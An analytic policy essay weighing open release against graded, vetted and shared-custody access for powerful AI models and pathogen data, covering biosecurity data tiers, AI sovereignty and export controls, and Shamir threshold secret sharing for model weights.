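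Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, since even a pen or a computer can be used for blackmail. The only sure way to prevent people from misusing a powerful model is therefore to withhold the model itself and offer them a restricted service instead. But the developer's staff, governments, and anyone who stole or bought the weights would still have the full version. If AI became extremely powerful, these people would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the regulators meant to supervise them. Ambitious people would then try to get control of the companies and agencies that held the models.

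He compares this with the period before the Enlightenment, when small elites kept education and political power to themselves because they did not trust ordinary people with either. He would rather trust people with AI and regulate how they use it. Someone who used a model to cause harm would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it.

The comparison with voting leaves out how much harm one person could do with a dangerous model. Millions of others can outvote a voter with terrible intentions, but if a model let one person start an epidemic, everyone else's good intentions would not undo the harm. Liability does not solve this either, because it would not deter Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

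Howard also argued in 2023 that there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) at less than 1% by 2043. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that three years later the US government was restricting access to models because of their hacking abilities. That makes his advice to wait look less safe.

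Howard's fear of concentrated power has held up better, because it does not depend on AI progressing slowly. A model capable enough to be very dangerous in a terrorist's hands would also be very valuable to a government that wanted to control its citizens. Showing that a model is dangerous is not enough to answer Howard, because the danger is also his reason for not wanting a few people to have it. Defenders of central custody also have to show that someone can keep those people in check.

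### Protecting the targets of attack

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, rather than on stopping the spread of a general tool. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to trick someone into revealing a password. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, it is hard to tell from the request whether the email is for a fraud or an ordinary sales campaign. The recipient's email provider can check who sent the email, where its links lead and how many other people received it, so the provider is better placed to stop the fraud.

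Howard had suggested something similar for biology and other sensitive fields. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, he wrote, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller and less intrusive one than restricting all the world's computers. He also expected AI to help find the weak points, reasoning that an AI system could not use a piece of infrastructure in an attack unless it could identify that infrastructure as useful.

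This approach works regardless of which AI model, if any, the attacker uses. A DNA supplier that checks its orders can stop someone who used a stolen model, a foreign model or no AI at all. Restrictions on one developer's model don't stop attackers from using another. People who favour central custody, including Bostrom, often want these protections too.

It takes time to put defences in place. Finding a weakness is often quicker than fixing it, particularly in a hospital or water company that runs old equipment and cannot easily shut it down. An attacker also needs only one unfixed weakness. If a developer releases a dangerous model before any defences are ready, a good plan for resilience will not help much.

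Resilience alone does not justify releasing everything now, because it fits equally well with Bostrom's stopgap, in which developers keep dangerous models private while others build the protections. The case for open release also depends on believing that defenders need those models to prepare, and that vetted access would leave out too many of them. The letter's signatories believe both. If they are right, keeping a model private weakens the protections that would make it safe to release.

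### Depending on foreign permission

Most countries have no company that can train a leading AI model, so their businesses and public services have to use foreign ones. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government has since lifted those controls, but a foreign hospital or ministry that relied on the models could have lost access overnight without doing anything wrong. Supporters of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use and govern AI without another country's permission, saw the controls as a warning. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes one analyst, Saif Khan, who expected many countries would now lean towards Chinese open-weight models.

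For these countries, it is an advantage that nobody can recall a released model. A government can download the weights, run them on computers inside its borders and keep using them even if it later falls out with the developer's government.

Many government-backed AI projects already build on open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were building their models, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch, and four did both. Even projects in rich countries use open weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten, with some government funding, built what was then Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's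 flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen.

However, a country that relies on open models may only exchange dependence on the United States for dependence on China. A downloaded model keeps working but gradually falls behind, so the country needs someone to publish the next one, and China may not always do so. On 16 October 2026, its Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the controls could cover the weights of models that have at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) or rank among the world's ten best. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold.

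China's draft AI export order exempts technology that is already public and promises quick, automatic licences for open-source exports. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* therefore concludes that little would change at first, but that Beijing could later withhold the licences. The controls would not apply to foreigners who use Chinese models as a hosted service, which Chinese companies can cut off. They would give the government a say over open-source releases, which companies cannot take back once people have downloaded the models.

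In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute, CNAS's Vivek Chilukuri saw the draft as a possible shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models. The draft was open for public comment until 15 November and may change, but it already shows that a country that received one model free cannot count on receiving the next one free.

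Sovereignty is a strong argument for letting a country keep a usable copy of a model, particularly one used to run hospitals or government offices, but a weaker one for releasing the model to everyone. A developer could instead transfer the weights privately to a foreign government, which could then use them without asking again. However, the developer and its own government would choose who qualified, and they might refuse the countries with the most reason to fear being cut off.

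### Open biological data

One argument for open biological data is that it can lead to discoveries nobody planned. The best example is the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Drug designers and other biologists often need to know a protein's shape because it largely determines what the protein can do, and finding it in a laboratory can take months or years.

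The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. Over the following decades, laboratories around the world added the structures they had worked out, and journals came to require this for publication. The bank kept the entries in a standard form, so a computer could compare the work of thousands of groups. From 1994, the organisers of a regular competition asked teams to predict structures that laboratories had found but not yet made public, which gave everyone a fair test of which prediction methods worked.

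AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict structures from this collection. Its second version did far better than its rivals in the 2020 competition, and biologists could then get a good prediction for many proteins in minutes or hours. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises part of the US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), puts the number of experimental structures used to train AlphaFold at about 200,000, more than any single laboratory could have produced.

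A scientist who deposited a protein structure in 1985 could not have predicted that it would be used for AlphaFold, and a custodian could not have approved a project that nobody had thought of. Because the data was public, many teams could try different methods, most of which did not work as well, and DeepMind, a company from outside traditional biology, could join in. If access had required permission, DeepMind might still have got it, but some of the people whose ideas it built on might not have applied.

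Openness was only part of the reason for this success. The National Academies consider the Protein Data Bank exceptional because its data is also plentiful, accurate and consistent. Most biological data is scattered across different formats and lacks the background information a model needs. The National Academies therefore ask federal agencies to treat biological databases as strategic assets, make them public, and pay for people to standardise, check and maintain them.

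Public databases hold millions of viral sequences but little functional data about them. Even for the virus that causes COVID-19, researchers have thoroughly measured the effects of only a small fraction of the possible mutations. The National Academies judged in 2025 that this shortage was a major reason AI models could not reliably design a new pathogen or predict how well a virus would spread. Some models have since become better at predicting parts of viral behaviour, but the shortage still matters.

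A large, tidy, public dataset unexpectedly made AlphaFold, a very useful model, possible, but a similar dataset on how viruses spread could also make a very dangerous model possible. The people who publish it may be no better at predicting the harm than the scientists who deposited protein structures in 1985 were at predicting the benefit.

The National Academies propose keeping data important to medicine accessible and watching for new datasets of functional pathogen data. Watching would give governments some warning of a new capability, but they could not take back a dataset that was already public when they noticed it. Someone would have to decide before publication whether to release this small group of datasets. The history of the Protein Data Bank is a very good reason to publish the great majority of biological data, including most protein structures.

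## The case for graded access to pathogen data and models

Some data about viruses would help both a vaccine designer and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Supporters of graded access think a custodian can give the vaccine designer access and refuse the other person by checking who is asking and limiting what they can take away. The checks become stricter as the assessed risk rises, and most data and models need none.

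Medical researchers already accept that they must apply to see patients' records. The researchers who made the best-known proposal for pathogen data argue, in a passage quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), that such rules, "although imperfect", have not prevented good science. They want governments to apply similar rules to a small amount of pathogen data.

### Five levels for pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues set out their Biosecurity Data Levels in February 2026, in a short policy article in *Science* and a more technical companion paper. The name echoes the biosafety levels used to contain live organisms in laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond. The researchers define each data level by what an AI model could learn from the data.

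| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything outside the levels below, which means the great majority of biology | Anyone | None; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with an account and a basic check | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual activity |
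| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, persist or escape detection | People whose identity the custodian has verified | As above, plus hardware security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe illness, evade immunity or resist treatment | People with approval for a particular use | As above, inside a trusted research environment |
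| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | People who have passed screening in advance | As above, plus facial recognition and fuller records of use |

BDL-1 is broad. Plants are eukaryotes, so it would include the newly sequenced genome of a virus that infects tomatoes. The upper levels are much narrower and consist largely of functional data.

Several of the technical controls are not ready. Bloomfield and colleagues say that hidden marks in the data may not survive editing, and that nobody yet understands normal use well enough to spot unusual activity. They think it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden throughout a research project, even from the people running the computers. For the riskiest data, the scheme therefore depends mostly on vetting people and keeping the data in one place.

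More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data after a 2025 conference at Asilomar in California. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves say the researchers backed data controls in general, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* says they endorsed the framework itself. Such controls have wide support among specialists, but a smaller group developed the five levels and calls them preliminary.

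### Why most data, and all existing data, would stay open

Jassi Pannu, a health security researcher at Johns Hopkins University who helped design the levels, guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she estimated that the top two levels would affect dozens of laboratories at most. Both figures are informed guesses, because nobody keeps a full count and outsiders know least about private laboratories.

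Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict only a small part of the data, because open data speeds up research and lets scientists check each other's work. They also think governments should be wary of limiting free expression. Pannu doubts that anyone could persuade academic groups to stop publishing their biological AI models. If custodians controlled the data needed to retrain an open model for harm, developers could keep publishing models with less worry. Functional data is practical to control because it is expensive to produce.

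The rules would cover only new data. GenBank, a public collection of genetic sequences, holds more than 40 petabytes, and people all over the world have copies of its data. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, thinks removing existing data would probably be futile. Removing it could also damage research and public health systems that rely on it.

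The scheme therefore depends on the prediction that the data most useful for designing dangerous viruses does not exist yet. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* gives this some support, reporting that in 2025 the US National Academies knew of no dataset that could train a model to design a completely new virus. Pannu expects much larger collections soon, because the US government and the OpenAI Foundation, among others, plan to pay for them. If she is right, a rule adopted now would cover most of the dangerous data, and each year of delay would leave more data outside it.

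### Choosing a level and appealing against it

Under the proposal, the scientist leading a study would choose a level for its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Pathogen Data Board. A local or regional committee would review the choice by a fixed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal decisions to an independent body.

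The deadline and the right of appeal are meant to avoid problems that scientists have had getting access to human genetic data. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of employees decide which scientists may see such data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. They also want the new Board to be independent of the NIH, because an agency that funds research may be too lenient about its risks.

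They want the rules to bind every laboratory, including those without government grants. If Congress is slow to act, they would accept temporary rules from the NIH. That would be quicker, but rules that the NIH attached to its grants would not cover the private laboratories that the government knows least about.

The definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 still need a lot of work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, since people can read those words differently, but their own definitions all use the same phrase. They say the Board should turn the definitions into specific lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until those lists exist, two careful committees could put the same dataset at different levels.

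Even good lists would not reliably catch dangerous combinations of records. A memo from the EBRC (2026), an American research consortium, warns that records that are low-risk separately may reveal how to reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics when combined. A committee that reviews one dataset at a time could approve each one and miss this risk. The memo recommends tiered controls on US federal biological data partly for this reason.

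### A project inside a trusted research environment

Suppose a university team wants to predict which variants of a human virus will escape existing vaccines, so that manufacturers can update them in time. It needs data linking mutations to immune evasion, which falls under BDL-3. Its project would go roughly as follows:

1. The team applies for access. The custodian checks the researchers, their institution and their plans, and they sign an agreement limiting the data to that project. They may also have to complete biosecurity training.
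2. The custodian prepares only the data that the project needs. If summaries of the genetic sequences are enough, the team works with those instead of the sequences themselves.
3. The team brings its code to the data. The code runs on isolated computers that accept no incoming internet connections, and the custodian may keep a public log of every job.
4. Staff check the results before the team can take them away. In health research they look for details that might identify a patient. Here they would also look for dangerous sequences, laboratory instructions and advice on enhancing a virus.
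5. If the team has trained a model on the most hazardous data, the weights stay inside.

The rule about weights exists because a researcher who left with them would take much of what the model had learned from the dataset. Models can also memorise parts of their training data, so the researcher might take some of the data too. One interviewee in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) described these tools as a condensed form of their training data. For less hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would let a model leave after safety tests, with conditions on its use.

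Keeping a model inside a facility makes its results harder to check, because other scientists could not download it and repeat the team's tests. They would have to apply to the facility and wait for approval.

Health researchers have used such facilities for years. OpenSAFELY, which opened in England in 2020, runs researchers' code on patients' medical records without showing them the records. The SAIL Databank in Wales replaces identifying details with codes and applies stricter controls to more sensitive data. Both are good evidence that scientists can do useful work on data they cannot download. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence does not cover large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters or a partnership with a large cloud company.

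Checking the results may also be harder than in health research. Trained staff can usually see whether a table of averages exposes a patient, but it is harder to tell whether predictions about a virus would help an attacker, particularly when the predictions are new and the vaccine team needs them in detail. If staff released only broad summaries, the project might be safe but of little use to a manufacturer.

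All this is expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees helping to cover its running costs. Pannu would prefer private operators to run the facilities because many researchers have been unhappy with government-run ones.

### Managed access to biological AI tools

Controls on new data don't address dangerous models that already exist. Carter and Butchello therefore propose grading the models themselves, in a framework that NTI published in January 2026. The framework has four risk levels, and the requirements at each level depend on whether someone wants to use a model through a hosted service or receive a full copy.

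| Risk level | Example of a tool | To use a hosted version | To receive the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Anyone | An identifiable, legitimate user |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of a virus commonly used in gene therapy | An identifiable, legitimate user | The same, with a reason to use the tool |
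| 4: high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new functional data | An identifiable, legitimate user with a reason to use the tool | The same, with a specific project that requires it |

An institutional email address might be enough to get a full copy of a level 2 tool. At level 3 the developer might hold a video call, check official identification and look for the applicant's publications. At level 4 it would also ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant document. When a sequence resembles part of a pathogen, companies that make DNA to order often go further and ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

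A developer has to decide which level its own tool belongs in. Carter and Butchello suggest a higher level if the tool learned from new experimental data, can produce designs very different from anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Most academic groups lack the expertise to assess how a weapons programme might use their model, so they would need outside help or at least a clearer guide.

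The requirements are lighter for hosted tools because the host can monitor use and keep its safeguards in place. Hosting can also widen access, since many biologists lack the computers or programming skills to run a large model. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, the successor to the model described earlier. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights. The company has both commercial and safety reasons for that rule.

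*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives another reason to vet people. They argue that filters work poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a filter that looks for known dangers will miss unfamiliar ones. This fits Anthropic's experience with the toxin researchers, whose work mostly passed its filters. The paper proposes three tiers of checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering checks.

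Vetting can fail in a different way, because an approved user may lie or be careless. Carter and Butchello want the licence to forbid users from sharing level 3 and 4 models, but someone with a full copy can break it. They also suggest letting approved users work with the weights on protected computers that prevent downloading. This seems much safer for level 4 tools, though it brings back the drawbacks of a trusted research environment.

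Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, likes the framework but doubts that academics will adopt it. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), he writes that promotion committees took years to credit open-source software, and that most would not see a managed release as a comparable achievement. Someone also has to keep a hosted tool running after the grant ends. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide free or cheap hosting, which deals with the cost but not the lost credit. Many journals also require open code and data, so a young researcher who follows the framework could find it harder to publish.

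### Vetted access to general models

Companies that host general AI models can grade access more simply, by keeping one set of weights and varying the safeguards around it. In 2026 Anthropic released a single model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with two levels of safeguards. OpenAI has limited access to the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

Graded access suits abilities that specialists need and most people do not. A single filter strict enough for the general public would interrupt a vaccine laboratory or a bank's security team many times a day, and loosening it for everyone would help attackers too. With two levels of safeguards, the company can give specialists what they need and still revoke any one specialist's access, but the arrangement depends on how well the company chooses them.

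Some life scientists are getting this kind of access through governments. The British government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which carries the government's announcement, the lab has £100 million of public money. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, trusted access and technical support.

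The companies can easily trust a national laboratory backed by a government. A small university group elsewhere may have equally good reasons to use the same models but no comparable backer to vouch for it. The companies also decide which models are relevant, so the British lab depends on their continued goodwill for its best tools.

Özcan and colleagues would also apply grading to open-weight models. Developers would release a model openly only when there was credible evidence that they could manage the risks, and would otherwise restrict it. The researchers found in 2025 that the industry had no common standard for this decision, so one company could publish, with little testing, a model that another would have judged too dangerous.

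### Would the tiers have slowed the COVID-19 response?

The start of an outbreak is a hard test for graded access because scientists need data about a dangerous virus immediately. Turner examines this problem for COVID-19 in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the virus's first genome openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, groups around the world were studying how its spike protein attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using this research to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

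Turner thinks much of the early functional data would have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this problem and want governments to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions with very little evidence, and it might not have met before.

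The damage would have depended on which data the rules delayed. The genome itself would probably have belonged in BDL-1, where a scientist needs an account and a basic check, so a well-run system might have delayed researchers by only a few hours. Vaccine designers also relied on earlier research into the first SARS virus, which had shown that the spike protein was important. Scientists could probably still have published a general finding like that, since Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to depend partly on the quantity of data. But delays in sharing new measurements of how mutations changed the spike protein could have been harmful.

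Pannu notes that designing the vaccine on a computer was very quick, while clinical trials, approval and distribution took much longer. Even so, a week's delay in design may delay the vaccine's distribution by a week, because trials cannot begin until there is a vaccine to test.

Turner wants an exemption that works quickly and does not depend on committees. Restrictions could, for example, lapse automatically once health authorities confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people, unless the panel voted to restore them. The drawback is that scientists would then publish functional data about a virus that might be able to cause a pandemic, and nobody could take the data back if the outbreak soon ended. Turner recognises that the reasons for sharing the data and the reasons for restricting it are strongest at the same time.

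Governments could avoid some of the conflict by approving vaccine and testing groups in advance, so they could start work in a trusted research environment on the first day of an outbreak. OpenSAFELY is encouraging because its builders got it running during the COVID-19 pandemic. But advance approval would not help a laboratory nobody had thought to include, and the first useful result in a new outbreak may well come from one of those. COVID-19 is a stronger reason to settle the exemption before adopting the tiers than to reject them.

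### Who would be left out

The usual signs that a scientist is legitimate favour people at rich, established institutions. A researcher at a new institute in a poor country may have a little-known employer, few publications and no institutional email address. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees raised this concern, and one wanted a person rather than an automatic system to judge applications. Some controls for BDL-3 could make this problem worse. One would identify users by how they type and move a cursor, which requires months of records that a visiting student would not have.

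Nationality could matter as much as money. American national laboratories have the computers, lawyers and staff to run a large access platform, but scientists abroad might struggle to use one owned by the US government. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* warns that during political disputes, governments can block access to the databases they run. The American export controls of June 2026 give foreign scientists a recent reason to worry about this. Some scientists also fear their own authorities, and might not want to give their names in case their research interests led to funding cuts or intimidation.

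Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Science* that security rules should not exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries. Carter and Butchello recommend published criteria and easy-to-use hosted tools, and suggest that existing networks could vouch for their members. One of the people they consulted stressed that access should be free or cheap for all legitimate users. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to building a platform of this kind for its own AI tools.

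These measures would help a scientist whom a custodian had overlooked or misjudged, but they would do little for one whose country the custodian's government had excluded, because an appeal to an American tribunal cannot change American foreign policy. Several regional platforms following the same rules would offer some protection, but would also create more places from which the data could leak.

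Exclusion could also weaken the scheme's security, because a country whose scientists cannot get into the American system has less reason to restrict its own data. According to PodRocket's *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, American laboratories generate most of the data that would fall into the upper tiers, so American rules alone would achieve a good deal at first. But Bloomfield and colleagues think every country with major biological laboratories must eventually adopt similar rules, since anyone can download data that another country publishes.

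### Whether the tiers restrict the right data

The upper tiers are based on the assumption that a model needs functional data to learn the most dangerous things. Pannu says this is an open question among biologists. Some expect genetic sequences to be enough, and point out that Evo 2 was trained only on DNA yet performs well on protein tasks. Others think sequences only record what exists in nature, and that a model also needs experimental data on the effects of changing a gene or protein.

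The best evidence for data controls comes from ESM3 and Evo 2, but neither test isolates the effect of functional data. Evo 2's training data excluded viral genomes, and ESM3's excluded all viral proteins. If anything, the Evo 2 result supports restricting viral sequences, which the framework mostly places in BDL-1.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from sequences alone. Strict controls on sequences would be far more disruptive, because doctors and public health agencies share sequences to follow ordinary outbreaks. Such controls would also come too late for sequences that people have already copied. Yassif says specialists have not yet worked out how broad the controls need to be, and that the controls may have to cover more than data about human pathogens.

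Researchers could test the assumption by training the same model with and without functional data and comparing what each version can do. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for more such experiments. The experiments would need tight security, since one of the two models might have the dangerous ability in question.

It still makes sense to protect the most detailed functional data in the meantime. Even if sequences prove sufficient for some tasks, functional data may make a model's predictions more reliable and so reduce the number of laboratory experiments an attacker needs. If Pannu is right that the upper tiers affect only dozens of laboratories, restricting this data unnecessarily would do fairly little harm. Much wider rules based on equally uncertain evidence could do more harm.

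### Government action so far

Nobody appears to have published a formal rebuttal of the *Science* article, and no government appears to have adopted its tiers, which Chan and colleagues were still calling a proposal in September 2026. The US Department of Homeland Security had earlier endorsed the underlying idea. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that the department recommended criteria for keeping some sensitive biological data out of public databases where AI models could learn from it.

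A RAND report published in August 2026 argues that governments should not rely on access controls alone. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, such controls might stop an individual with few resources, but a state or a well-funded group could get around them. The report also recommends that companies share warnings with each other. Someone who tries several AI models and orders materials from several suppliers may look harmless to each company, and the pattern becomes visible only when the companies share information.

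The Trump administration has introduced a government-wide policy on high-risk biological research. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, scientists, their institutions and federal agencies must identify the most dangerous projects before the government funds them. That may prevent some hazardous data from being produced. But a check on public grants does not cover companies that fund their own experiments, or control who may download the data.

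## The case for shared custody, where several parties must agree

Under graded access, one custodian usually still holds all the data and decides who may use it, so a great deal depends on that custodian being careful and fair. Supporters of shared custody want to reduce this dependence by requiring several parties to agree.

### How to split a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open, but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need a separate lock to keep out each possible group of five. That comes to 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

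Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaced the locks with algebra. Two points are enough to fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and so on. To split a secret number among five people so that any three can recover it:

1. The owner picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and uses them to define the curve *y* = secret + *ax* + *bx*². At *x* = 0, the height of the curve is the secret.
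2. The owner gives each person the height of the curve at a different point, from *x* = 1 to *x* = 5. These five heights are the shares.
3. The owner destroys the secret and the two random numbers.
4. When three people pool their shares, they can work out the only curve that fits all three, and read off its height at *x* = 0.

Suppose the secret is 7, *a* is 2 and *b* is 3. The shares are then 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. The first three people can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two people cannot, because for every possible secret there is a curve that fits both of their shares. Real systems replace ordinary arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. A thief who gets two shares then learns nothing about the secret, however powerful the thief's computers are, because every possible secret is still exactly as likely as it was before the theft.

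The same method works for any number of shares, *n*, and any threshold, *k*. Each share is about as large as the secret, so splitting a model's weights directly would be wasteful. The owner would instead encrypt the weights and split the key, which is far smaller. The owner can keep as many backups of the encrypted file as they like, since nobody can read it without the key.

### One holder, five copies or five shares

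Shamir points out that keeping a key in one well-guarded place is secure but unreliable, because a computer failure or a sudden death could make the data permanently inaccessible. Extra copies solve that problem but give thieves more chances to steal the key.

A made-up example shows how much a threshold helps. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance each year of being hacked, bribed or careless enough to lose what they hold. Each also has a 10% chance of being unavailable or refusing when someone makes a legitimate request. Suppose for now that custodians fail independently of one another.

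| Arrangement | Chance of exposure in a year | Chance that a legitimate request fails | Chance of exposure with an added 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Five holders, each with a full copy | 9.6% | 0.001% | 10.5% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.008% | 0.86% | 1.0% |
| Five shares, all five needed | Almost zero | 41% | 1.0% |

If five custodians each hold a full copy, a thief has to succeed only once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With a three-of-five scheme, the thief has to succeed against at least three custodians. There are ten possible groups of three, so the chance is roughly 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or 0.008%, about 250 times lower than the 2% chance for a single holder.

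The three-of-five scheme is also more reliable than a single holder, because a legitimate request fails only if at least three custodians are missing or refuse. Five full copies are more reliable still, because any one copy is enough. Requiring all five shares makes theft extremely unlikely, but it also lets any one custodian block a request, and 41% of requests fail.

### When the holders share a weakness

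The last column of the table drops the assumption that custodians fail independently. It adds a 1% chance each year of an event that exposes everything at once, such as a flaw in software that all of them use. The risk for the three-of-five scheme rises from 0.008% to about 1%, and the shared event accounts for more than 99% of it. The scheme now reduces the risk to a third of that with a single holder, compared with a 250-fold reduction in the simpler example.

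Requiring all five shares would not help, because the flaw exposes all five. The custodians would do better to use different software and keep their shares in different places, under different managers. That costs more, and each additional system needs its own security staff.

Custodians can also act together on purpose. If five employees each hold a share but all take orders from the same chief executive, the scheme protects against a rogue employee but not against the chief executive. Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who have to cooperate. Rivals are less likely to collude but more likely to refuse each other's reasonable requests.

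Shamir recognised that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group. He proposed choosing *k* and *n* so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can stop it. In a three-of-five scheme, any three custodians can either act or block action. In a four-of-five scheme, any two can block action, and about 8% of legitimate requests would fail with the figures above.

Shares also become less safe as they age. If the custodians in the example kept the same shares for ten years, a thief would have a 4.6% chance of collecting three. Shamir's solution is to draw a new random curve with the same secret and give everyone a new share, which cannot be combined with the old ones. If the custodians did this every year and destroyed their old shares, the ten-year risk would be about 0.08%, again ignoring shared flaws.

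### Voting on whether to release

A threshold can protect against bad judgement as well as theft. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, five well-meaning holders each had a 15.9% chance of misjudging whether to release a model. The table shows how often the group gets it wrong under different rules, assuming the holders' mistakes are independent.

| Who has to agree to a release | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of withholding a beneficial one |
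|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| A single custodian | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Three of five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| All five | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The earlier example showed that majority rule is safer than a single custodian, and it also withholds fewer beneficial models. Requiring unanimity for release reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic holder then decides.

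If wrongly releasing a model would do far more harm than wrongly withholding it, a four-of-five rule may be better than a simple majority. It would make harmful releases about eleven times rarer, but it would also withhold nearly a fifth of the beneficial models, at least for a while. None of these rules helps if all five holders rely on the same faulty safety test, so the holders need separate sources of advice as well as separate votes.

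Splitting a key among several parties does not prevent them from breaking their agreement once they have recovered it. Three holders might recover a key to let a vaccine laboratory run a model, and one of them might then keep a copy of the weights. To prevent that, the parties also have to control the computer on which they use the key.

### Stored weights and running models

Shamir imagined a company whose cheques need three executives' approval. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the company's signing key. The signing machine reads any three cards, creates the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A dishonest executive would need two accomplices, and someone who opened the machine between signatures would find no key to steal.

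A hosted AI model answers requests continuously, so its weights have to stay usable in the memory of many chips for as long as the service runs. The people who control those computers may be able to copy the weights, however many people had to approve starting the service. Splitting the key among several parties also doesn't stop a customer from asking the model for dangerous help, or a rival from using its answers to train a similar model.

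A split key is therefore most useful for a model that people rarely run, such as a dangerous biological model used for a few approved projects a year, or for backup copies of a model in daily use.

AI companies have adopted a simpler version called multi-party authorisation, in which an employee needs a colleague's approval to access the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced a two-person rule. This protects well against a stolen password or one disloyal employee. But ordinary software usually enforces the rule, so an administrator who controls that software might be able to bypass it. Another weakness is that everyone who can approve a request works for the same company.

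Confidential computing could extend shared control to a model while it is running. It uses an enclave, a part of a computer chip designed to hide its contents even from the computer's operators. Each key holder can verify which program the enclave is running before sending their share of the key. The key holders might agree, for example, to a program that answers questions about vaccine design but never exports the model's weights. The enclave would then combine the shares and decrypt the model internally, where no key holder could copy it.

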